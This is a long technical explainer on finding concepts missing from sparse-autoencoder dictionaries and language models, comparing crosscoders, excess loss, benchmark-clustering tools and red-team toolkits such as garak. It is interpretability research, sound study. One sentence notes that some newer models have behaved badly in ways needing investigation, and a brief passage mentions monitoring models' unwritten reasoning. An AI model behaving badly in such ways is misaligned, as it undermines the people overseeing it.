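### A good fit with most features missing

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by making artificial activations from features they chose. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200 random directions. They trained four popular kinds of SAE on this data, giving each one 3,200 entries, enough for the whole list, and the right level of sparsity.

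In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. Three kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features, found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because its stricter rule allows fewer alternative ways to rebuild the activations.

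In the second version, feature frequency varied widely, as in real text, from about once in 16 activations to about once in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

These frequencies explain why the fit reveals so little about missing features. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity in the data, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that found exactly that 43% would miss more than half of the features, but the missing ones would account for little more than 1% of the activity. Since TopK left 29% of the variance unexplained, most of its error probably came from inaccuracy on features it had found rather than from features it had missed.

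The test is probably harsher than reality in one respect. It packs 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, so they overlap a good deal, while a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. The audits by Li and colleagues also use TopK SAEs, which did best in this test. But a coverage audit is most useful for rare concepts, and TopK SAEs missed those as well.

Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to compare normal SAEs with versions in which part of the network was frozen at random values or kept close to them. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay near its random starting point during training. The restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. A standard score for how well a short description predicts where a feature fires was 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for the normal ones.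 Like the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on random language models, the restricted SAEs passed the usual tests without having learned what those tests are supposed to detect. An auditor could label the features of such a dictionary and calculate a coverage score from them, and the score would look normal.

### A class of images left out of the SAE's training

Artificial data has known features but no real concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, come closer to the auditor's situation by withholding a real concept from an SAE while leaving it in the model. They used DINOv3, a network that turns images into vectors, and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. DINOv3 represents one class, a freshwater fish called the tench, so clearly that a linear classifier can separate it from the other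 nine almost perfectly. They then trained SAEs on DINOv3's vectors with the tench photographs left out.

The tench is therefore an omitted concept in the strict sense, because the model has it and the dictionary could not have learned it. To see what remained, Zhang and colleagues searched for the combination of features whose joint activation best identified the tench photographs.

When the training data included tench, a TopK SAE had a single feature that identified the class with an F1 score of 0.98. Without tench, no single feature did this, but the best combination of features from other classes still reached 0.80. For a ReLU SAE, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the photographs its combination flagged as tench, 94% were correct, but it found only 61% of all the tench photographs.

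The dictionary could thus express much of a concept that its training data never contained. This is encouraging for using SAE features to detect new things. But in a coverage audit, it could make the concept look covered when it isn't, because photographs of other classes could separately activate every feature in the combination. An auditor would see the gap only by checking whether those features ever fire together, and would need to know which ones to check.

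Leaving out the tench hardly affected the other classes, whose error changed by between −0.009 and +0.012. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a selective drop could be a sign that the dictionary lacks a concept. It might be, but they could measure the drop only because they had photographs labelled "tench".

The same paper shows that a concept can be partly in a dictionary and partly outside it. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using tokens grouped by their first letter. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. Most were too broad. The feature for "b", for instance, also covered "getBean" and "listBox". Others were incomplete. In one dictionary, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", 306 of which activated a feature for the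 fragment "st" instead. A labeller would probably describe such features as "words starting with b" and "words starting with s", and an audit would then measure coverage of concepts that only approximate the labels.

### Attempts to recover what is missing

Some error might arise because the SAE's dictionary has the right features but its encoder selects poorly among them. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for a better set of features for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The other repairs try to extend the dictionary instead.

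One way to extend a dictionary is to train another SAE on its reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues did this separately for the linear and nonlinear error of a dictionary with about 16,000 features, using about 100 million tokens for each. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Descriptions of its features also predicted where they fire about five percentage points better. Both differences fit the idea that the linear error contains more omitted concepts, but they are small, and both SAEs left more than half of their target unexplained. The experiment was designed to compare the two kinds of error, so it didn't identify which concepts the new features stand for or how many the original dictionary lacked.

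Retraining on text in which the missing concepts are common is usually more practical. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialised SAE. They start with an ordinary SAE, use a small sample of text from the domain of interest to search a much larger collection for similar passages, and then continue training the SAE on those passages. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

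Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the specialised SAE had picked up rare concepts. They listed the ten words that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, and checked which words from the physics papers appeared in at least one list. The specialised SAE's lists included far more of the rare words than those of an SAE that had continued training on general web text, and many of these words were physics terms. This is good evidence that the dictionary now responds to more of the domain's vocabulary, but weaker evidence about concepts, since a feature that promotes a word may represent little more than its spelling.

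Specialised SAEs were also tested on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses. In its training biographies every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Removing the gender-related features found by the specialised SAEs, which needed only five biographies as a starting sample, raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by 12.5%. But gender is one of the more common concepts in biographies, so the result doesn't show how well the method recovers rare ones.

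Muhamed and colleagues also address the problem with averages directly, by changing what the SAE minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. They use a tilted loss that gives more weight to the worst cases:

tilted loss = (1/t) · ln(average of e^(t · loss))

A larger t gives the worst cases more influence. If one token in 10,000 has a loss of 16, as in the example with a and b, and the rest have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.0016, so learning b would barely reduce it. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 6.8, nearly all of it from that one token. Muhamed and colleagues report that SAEs trained this way detect more rare concepts, but their features give less precise control over any one concept. Tilting also gives more weight to tokens that have high loss for other reasons, and results from Engels and colleagues suggest that there are many of these.

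To use a specialised SAE, the company would first have to suspect that its dictionary was weak on Korean slang. It would then need a sample of the slang and a large collection of text that includes it. Even then, the method can add the concept of gapbunssa to the dictionary only if the model has learned it.

Another option is to train several SAEs with different random starting values and combine their dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared nine for Pythia 160M, a small research model. When they compared only two, 42% of the features were shared. With all nine, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so each new dictionary had features that the earlier ones lacked. Some of these must be concepts that the earlier dictionaries omitted.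 Others may be new ways of dividing up concepts that were already covered. This is closer to the view of Paulo and Belrose, who regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations and don't expect any dictionary to be exhaustive.

### The prospect of a complete list

A complete dictionary would include every concept the model has learned, so an auditor would have to worry only about those it never learned. Building one is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which made the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's original aim as fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking the model down into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned to research that could help with safety in the next 6 to 18 months,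 including ways to monitor what models are thinking but don't write down. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Two of the groups with the most experience of large dictionaries are not counting on having a complete one soon, and an auditor shouldn't either. Their decisions don't prove that a complete list is impossible. Much of Lindsey's reasoning is about urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now.

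Not everyone agrees that a dictionary is needed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most of a network's own neurons make sense without a second network to untangle them. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and it contradicts the assumption behind most SAE research. If it holds for language models, an auditor could count neurons directly, and fewer of the model's concepts would be missing from the auditor's list.

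## Using other models and encoders as the reference

An auditor who can't get a complete list of features from one model can take a list from another. Suppose a second language model learned gapbunssa from Korean forums, and its dictionary has a feature for the word. If the company with the Korean chats audits its dataset with that dictionary, gapbunssa can appear on the list of gaps even if the company's own model never learned the word.

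The word still has to get through all six steps, now in the second model, and the anchors still have to contain it. The list also doesn't show whether gapbunssa is an unlearned or an omitted concept in the company's own model, so the company would still have to ask that model what the word means.

### Borrowing features from another language model

Li and colleagues tested whether one model's features could help other models detect toxicity, using Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had Llama write a synthetic dataset based on its own features, then used that dataset to train a classifier on top of each model. AUPRC rose from 38.97 to 49.12 for Llama, from 27.66 to 47.23 for Mistral and from 51.44 to 68.20 for Qwen2. Texts written to fill gaps in the coverage of one model's features are evidently useful to other models too.

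A larger experiment separately varied the model whose features define the gaps, the model that writes the texts, and the model that learns from them. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 each filled every role, which gives 27 combinations. Each model gained most from another model's features. Llama's worked best for Qwen2 and Mistral, and Mistral's worked best for Llama. For Qwen2, switching from its own features to Llama's added between 1.60 and 5.13 points, depending on which model wrote the texts.

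We would expect this result if each dictionary lacked some useful concepts that another contained. But Llama's features may just be cleaner. A feature that fires on one clear kind of request is easier to describe accurately, and any model can write better texts from an accurate description. Li and colleagues lean towards this view, calling Llama's features higher-quality targets. The number of features on each list may also matter. Mistral had the most uncovered features on this task, and Qwen2 had the fewest that the labeller rated as definitely toxic. If the number of texts depended on the number of features, Qwen2's list would have produced a smaller dataset on fewer topics.

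Llama was the most reliable writer of the three models, but its features helped Qwen2 whichever model wrote the texts, so better writing explains less of the difference.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a new feature source changes the concepts, their descriptions and possibly the number of texts. A researcher could sort Llama's features into those with a close counterpart in Qwen2's dictionary and those without one, then write the same number of texts for each group. If Llama's advantage comes from concepts missing from Qwen2's features, the features without a counterpart should help more. Even then, most of them would probably represent concepts that Qwen2 learned but its dictionary lacks, rather than concepts it never learned. The toxicity features that Li and colleagues give as examples are about robbery, hard drugs and cheating in exams, all of which surely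 appear in the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues also take the results as evidence that the three models have a shared feature space. This would make synthetic data easier to reuse, but it would make a second model less useful for finding gaps, because its dictionary would have fewer concepts to add to the first.

The Competency Gaps method can also use another model's SAE, because its performance score can combine one model's feature activations with another model's right and wrong answers. If the features came from a model that had learned gapbunssa, wrong answers by the company's model could lower the score for gapbunssa itself. The resulting gaps would no longer describe what the audited model represents, which is an advantage when looking for concepts it never learned.

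### A vision encoder as the reference

The reference can also be a different kind of model from the one being audited. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that image generators fail to draw. It uses features from DINOv2, a separate network that turns images into vectors and does not generate images.

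They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's vectors for 1.28 million photographs. They then took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and gave the captions to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Every real picture therefore had a counterpart from each generator with the same caption. The measure for feature k is:

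δ(k) = σ(average activation on generated images − average activation on real images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 means the feature is equally active on both sets of images. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

As written, this formula would hardly react to rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one real image in a thousand, with an activation of 10, and in no generated image. Its average activation on real images is 0.01, so δ is 0.4975, which looks almost perfect. The published scores seem more sensitive than this, because they include a normalisation step and rare concepts show some of the largest deviations.

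All four generators suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. None reproduced the plain white areas of documents, even when the caption specified them. Other gaps were specific to one generator. For example, Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three drew.

To check the method, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for a suppressed concept, generated five images from each prompt, and inspected the results themselves. They report this test for two concepts. The method had flagged bird feeders as suppressed in Kandinsky but not in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kandinsky sometimes drew a string or a holder but generally failed to draw a whole feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. For shiny DVD discs the result was reversed, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew little more than the round hole.

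This check is valuable because a person can recognise a bird feeder without the SAE. It is good evidence that these two gaps are real, but it doesn't measure how many gaps the method misses, since the method had already found both concepts. The stray strings and holes also show that false coverage can arise in images when features for an object's parts fire on a picture that lacks the object.

This design can measure coverage of a concept that has no feature in the generator, as long as DINOv2's dictionary has one. The missing-feature problem then applies to DINOv2 instead of the generators. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis will miss concepts that DINOv2 or its SAE represents poorly. The method also measures only what a generator draws, and a generator might represent bird feeders internally without being able to draw one.

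The company could try something similar with text by running real group chats and its own model's replies to them through a Korean text encoder. It could then look for features that fire on people's messages but never on the model's replies. Gapbunssa would show up if the encoder had learned it.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text, computes one strength for each feature, and uses these strengths to rebuild both activations. Every feature has two directions, dᴬ for model A and dᴮ for model B. Their lengths indicate which model uses the feature:

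R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A's activations, so it looks exclusive to A. If A learned from Korean chats and B is the company's model, the features with values near 1 should include the concepts that the company's model lacks.

Many features that look exclusive to one model are shared by both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traced the false cases to the sparsity penalty, which grows with the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. With a penalty weight of 1, keeping the base direction would add 0.3 to the penalty and reduce the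 squared error by only 0.09. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and a concept that both models represent appears to be exclusive to the chat model.

In a second fault with the same effect, the base model represents the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from a different combination of features.

Minder and colleagues detect both faults by taking the chat direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and finding the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. They then compare the two:

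ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error distinguishes the two faults. An ordinary crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these tests. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps the strongest features instead of penalising length, largely avoided both faults.

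A false exclusive feature can lead an auditor to think a model never learned a concept that it represents weakly, and the company might then collect far more messages than the model needs.

The base and chat versions of Gemma have the same architecture and share most of their training. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, including the pair Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Such models may split the same text into different tokens, such as "1989" in one and "198" followed by "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore matched stretches of text and compared the activations at the end of each.

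They also changed the crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the error for both models. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at zero. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that ended up in a reserved part, and others matched no concept.

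In the real models, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed its own model's answers as expected but had almost no effect when they tried to transfer it to the other model. Earlier research had led them to look for political differences like these, but they had not expected to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses requests for copyrighted text. That finding is more encouraging for an auditor, who doesn't know beforehand what is missing.

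Still, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features in the reserved parts captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen, to be followed by other tests. Its results also depend on chance, since the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three training runs that differed in their random starting values.

They also point out that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept. Llama has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's feature for party positions, but it may still have learned the concept. A crosscoder can therefore suggest gapbunssa as an unlearned concept, but someone still has to test the company's model on it. Another reason for caution is that the reserved parts have a fixed size, and training will tend to fill them even if the models differ in fewer concepts.

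### Comparing predictions instead of features

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models without using either model's activations. It represents each word in a large text sample as a vector of 770 numbers. The first 768 come from Longformer, a separate text encoder, and describe the word in context. The other two are the probabilities the two language models assigned to the word, based on the text before it.

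Tjuatja and Neubig then train an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors, giving the two probabilities extra weight so they aren't lost among the other 768 numbers. Each feature picks out a group of similar words in similar contexts. They keep the groups in which one model predicts clearly better, meaning the median difference in probability is above 0.1 or the typical ratio is above about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups, and they correct or discard labels that don't fit.

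They applied this to about 80 million words, using models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. Models with 13 billion parameters did better than those with 7 billion on old-fashioned spelling and dialect, which fits the evidence that smaller models learn fewer rare things. Llama and OLMo models of the same size predicted the text almost equally well overall, but comparing them produced the largest number of groups, so models with similar averages can still differ in many specific ways.

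Some of the differences also appeared in what the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which of the two 13-billion-parameter models would produce each one more often. Six of the predictions held up in statistical tests. They could not at first test the prediction for "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", because the string was too rare. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times in Llama's writing and never in OLMo's.

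This approach could reveal an unlearned concept even if neither language model had a feature for it. If a Korean model predicts the words after gapbunssa much better than the company's model does, their probabilities for those words will differ. But the company would need an encoder that represents Korean slang, or the SAE might group gapbunssa with unrelated words. A dictionary of 3,000 features is also unlikely to give one rare word its own feature, and Tjuatja and Neubig ignore features that fire on fewer than ten words. If both models predict the words after gapbunssa equally badly, the comparison will find no difference.

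### Blind spots that models share

All of these methods fail if the reference and the audited model lack the same concept. Correlations between image generators give some idea of how often this happens. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues found that the δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.46 with Kandinsky's and 0.41 with PixArt's. All four generators were trained on LAION-5B or data derived from it, which may be why even quite different designs share some gaps.

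There is more evidence for language models, although it concerns wrong answers rather than unlearned concepts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may be due to the questions, since some wrong answers are likely to mislead any model or person.

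Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The fact that a reference model comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that its gaps are different.

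Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what a lower correlation is worth. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

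The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it depended much more on which models were paired than on whether they came from different families.

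The same formula applies to unlearned concepts if p₁ and p₂ are the shares of a task's concepts that each model lacks. Suppose the company's model lacks 30% of the concepts in Korean group chats. The table compares three possible references, using the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 for illustration.

| Reference model | Concepts it lacks | Correlation | Concepts both models lack | Share of the company's gaps it could reveal |
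| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model, same family | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| General model, different family | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| Korean specialist, same family | 10% | 0.36 | 7.9% | 74% |

Changing the model family helps a little, but choosing a model that has learned more about Korean chats helps much more. The last column is a best case because it assumes the reference's dictionary has a feature for everything the model has learned. The correlation could also be higher for rare words than for true-or-false claims, since a word that is scarce on the web is scarce in most developers' training data.

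The model that scores higher on the task does not reliably know more of the relevant concepts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama was worse than Qwen2 at detecting toxicity but provided better features for it. The company would do better to ask each candidate model about a sample of Korean slang before choosing one.

A coverage audit could also use several references, as long as it combines their lists instead of taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. An audit can benefit from that one model, because a single dictionary with a feature for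 gapbunssa is enough to put the word on the list. The 98.4% figure is somewhat inflated, since one model in 15 can easily pick the right option by luck. Each extra list also adds doubtful features that someone has to check.

Combining lists doesn't help with concepts that are too new for all of the models. A reference with a later training cutoff may have learned words that spread after the company's model finished training, but no model from any family or developer will have a feature for a word that Korean teenagers started using last month.

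## Using prediction loss, task results and human lists as the reference

The company can still detect a word that new by checking how well the model predicts what people wrote after it. A language model predicts each token in a real group chat from the ones before, and the company can compare each prediction with the token that actually came next. If the predictions are poor after a particular word, the model may not know the word, whether or not any dictionary has a feature for it. Lists of concepts compiled by people and wrong answers on tasks can also reveal such gaps, because they don't depend on the model's features either.

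### Prediction loss on real text

The loss at token xᵢ measures how unexpected the token was:

L(xᵢ) = −ln P(xᵢ | the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.1 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Suppose people often apologise after writing gapbunssa. A model that hasn't learned the word is likely to give the apology a low probability, so its loss on the apology is high.

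However, loss is also high on tokens that no model could predict, such as the digits of a phone number. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss fell noticeably on 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, and rose on 12%. It stayed high on the remaining 11%, which they think is probably because those tokens are inherently unpredictable. But an unlearned concept would also keep the loss high, so an auditor who dismisses such tokens as noise could also miss gapbunssa.

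A second model can help to separate the two cases. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) subtracts the loss of a model trained on separate data, on the assumption that whatever this model can't predict is irreducible. Lin and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens and call the result excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the audited model − loss of the reference model

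The table shows how this could work in the Korean chats, with invented probabilities.

| Next token | Audited model: probability (loss) | Reference model: probability (loss) | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A digit in a phone number | 0.10 (2.3) | 0.10 (2.3) | 0 |
| "Sorry", soon after gapbunssa | 0.01 (4.6) | 0.40 (0.9) | 3.7 |
| "Sorry", soon after a word coined last month | 0.01 (4.6) | 0.01 (4.6) | 0 |

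Subtraction removes the phone number and keeps gapbunssa, but it also removes the new word, because neither model has learned it. An excess loss of zero can therefore mean either that the token is random or that both models lack the same concept. To find very recent words, the company would have to return to the ordinary loss and have Korean speakers read the passages that both models predict badly.

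The best evidence that excess loss identifies useful material comes from training experiments. Lin and colleagues trained the small model on only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Its average score on nine tests, mostly of maths, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 70% of the tokens, the average was 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. High excess loss evidently marks things a model has yet to learn and can learn. But these results are averages over billions of tokens, so they don't measure how reliably the method would find one rare concept.

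The reference in these experiments was a copy of the same base model, trained further on about half a billion tokens of carefully chosen maths text. The company could do the same with Korean chats, without borrowing another developer's model. The copy would still lack every concept the original lacks, except those it learned from the extra chats. It might not learn a word that appears in only two of them.

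A fixed reference also goes out of date as the audited model improves. In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead copy the current model at regular intervals and give each copy a few training steps that include validation data, a sample of the text the developer cares about. The difference between the copy and the current model then determines which tokens to train on next. They report that this consistently beats earlier selection methods. A fixed reference is probably good enough for a single audit, but a company that repeats the audit after each round of training should update it. In both designs, the text used to train the reference largely determines which gaps can appear.

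Excess loss can also be high when the model is not missing a concept. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reverses the subtraction to find where a model predicts a text from its training data better than a reference model does. The difference can be large on a number that only one of the models saw in training. In an audit, a reference that has memorised a chat will predict its phone numbers, so the excess loss will be high even though no concept is involved. The company can reduce this risk by using private chats, or ones written after the reference's training cutoff.

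Even a real gap appears only as a position in a text, often a few tokens after the word that caused it. Someone still has to work out what the model is missing, perhaps with a tool like BehaviorBox that groups similar cases.

### Grouping wrong answers into weaknesses

Several tools find weaknesses by describing test questions in words and looking for kinds of question that a model often gets wrong. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a benchmark into a tree of skills. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups questions with similar descriptions and keeps splitting the groups until it reaches single questions. A language model then describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups inside it. On the maths benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini correctly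 answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

EvalTree reports a group of questions as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. Every sufficiently large subgroup must also be below the threshold, which prevents EvalTree from reporting a weakness in algebra when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A model whose true accuracy is 60% would get 16 or fewer out of 40 questions right less than 1% of the time, so a score of 16 is good evidence of a weakness. But the same model would get three out of three questions wrong about 6% of the time (0.4³). At this threshold, three questions about gapbunssa are therefore too few to show a weakness at the usual 5% level, even if the model fails all three.

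It's difficult to measure how many weaknesses such a tool misses, because nobody has a complete list for a real model. Zeng and colleagues therefore generated results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses they had chosen. EvalTree recovered these better than two earlier tools for most lengths of the list that each tool produced. They also generated training questions for the weaknesses that EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training on these questions improved accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics questions.

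These descriptions come from another language model's reading of the questions, so a weakness can appear on the list even if the audited model has no feature for it. But a description can still be too broad to show a narrow concept. EvalTree prompts the language model to leave out a question's specific content, so a question about gapbunssa might become "interpreting informal Korean expressions" and be grouped with much easier slang. That would be false coverage in the descriptions, although an auditor could still find the word by reading the individual questions.

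The reference can also be wrong. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one group of ethically sensitive conversations. Many of the requests in this group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the apparent weakness came from the voters' preferences.

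EvalTree also covers only skills that at least one question in the benchmark tests. AutoDetect, a tool that Bohacek and colleagues describe, writes its own questions. One language model divides a task into points to test, another writes questions and adapts them to areas where the audited model does poorly, and a third marks the answers. AutoDetect has 715 points to test across 116 categories in maths, coding and instruction following. It can test things that no existing benchmark covers, but only if its language models can write questions about them and mark the answers.

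Bohacek and colleagues compared their feature-based method, Competency Gaps, with AutoDetect and with garak, a toolkit that tests models for security and safety problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each of the other tools' categories to SAE features, then checked whether Competency Gaps flagged the same categories as weak. It flagged 97 of the 98 weaknesses the other tools reported. This table's final column, which adds up their counts, makes the agreement less impressive.

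| Tool and audited model | Categories compared | Weak according to the tool | Of these, also flagged by Competency Gaps | All categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma 2 2B | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

Competency Gaps flagged 251 of the 254 categories, and a method that flagged everything would have found all 98 weaknesses. It flagged so many partly because it counts a category as a gap even if only some of the matching features are gaps. For Gemma, Bohacek and colleagues report more than 10,000 gaps outside AutoDetect's categories, from a dictionary of roughly 16,000 features. So the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the two approaches find the same weaknesses.

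The matching is also a problem. Gemini could leave a category unmatched, but it found at least one feature for each. For garak's category of requests that a model should refuse, the matches in Gemma included "references to bans or prohibitions" and "interrogative forms and expressions of uncertainty". These are only loosely related to refusing a request. If gapbunssa were on such a list, Gemini might well match it to a feature for informal Korean.

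Another of their comparisons shows that loosely matched features can give a benchmark high coverage of a quality it doesn't test. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model to judge whether benchmark questions require each of seven qualities, including creativity. It classified almost none of the questions in GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, as requiring creativity. But of the features matched to the seven qualities, those for creativity had the highest average coverage on GSM8K. The same thing happened on two other benchmarks. Perhaps these features, despite their labels, fire on the stories in which school maths problems are set.

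### Lists made by people

An auditor can avoid the limits of existing questions by starting from a list of what the task requires. For medicine, an auditor could use the Human Disease Ontology, which has 11,872 diseases with their synonyms, and for Korean slang, the neologisms that Kim and colleagues collected. School curricula are useful because they include the basic ideas that more advanced ideas depend on. Lists of hazards, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, help an auditor see which omissions would matter most, but their categories are often so broad that a few examples could seem to cover them.

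Expert testing and incident reports, by contrast, start from failures. A Korean moderator who never thought to put gapbunssa on a list might still notice the company's assistant replying cheerfully to someone who has just written it, and report the mistake. But these sources cover only mistakes that people notice and report, and a polite reply that misses the point may never lead to a complaint.

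With such a list, the company can calculate a different kind of coverage, the share of listed concepts that appear in its dataset. A concept the model never learned can lower this share if it is missing from the dataset. In the earlier example with 220 concepts, the 20 that the model never learned would count like any others. To check whether a text contains a concept, the company should use people or a text search rather than the model's features.

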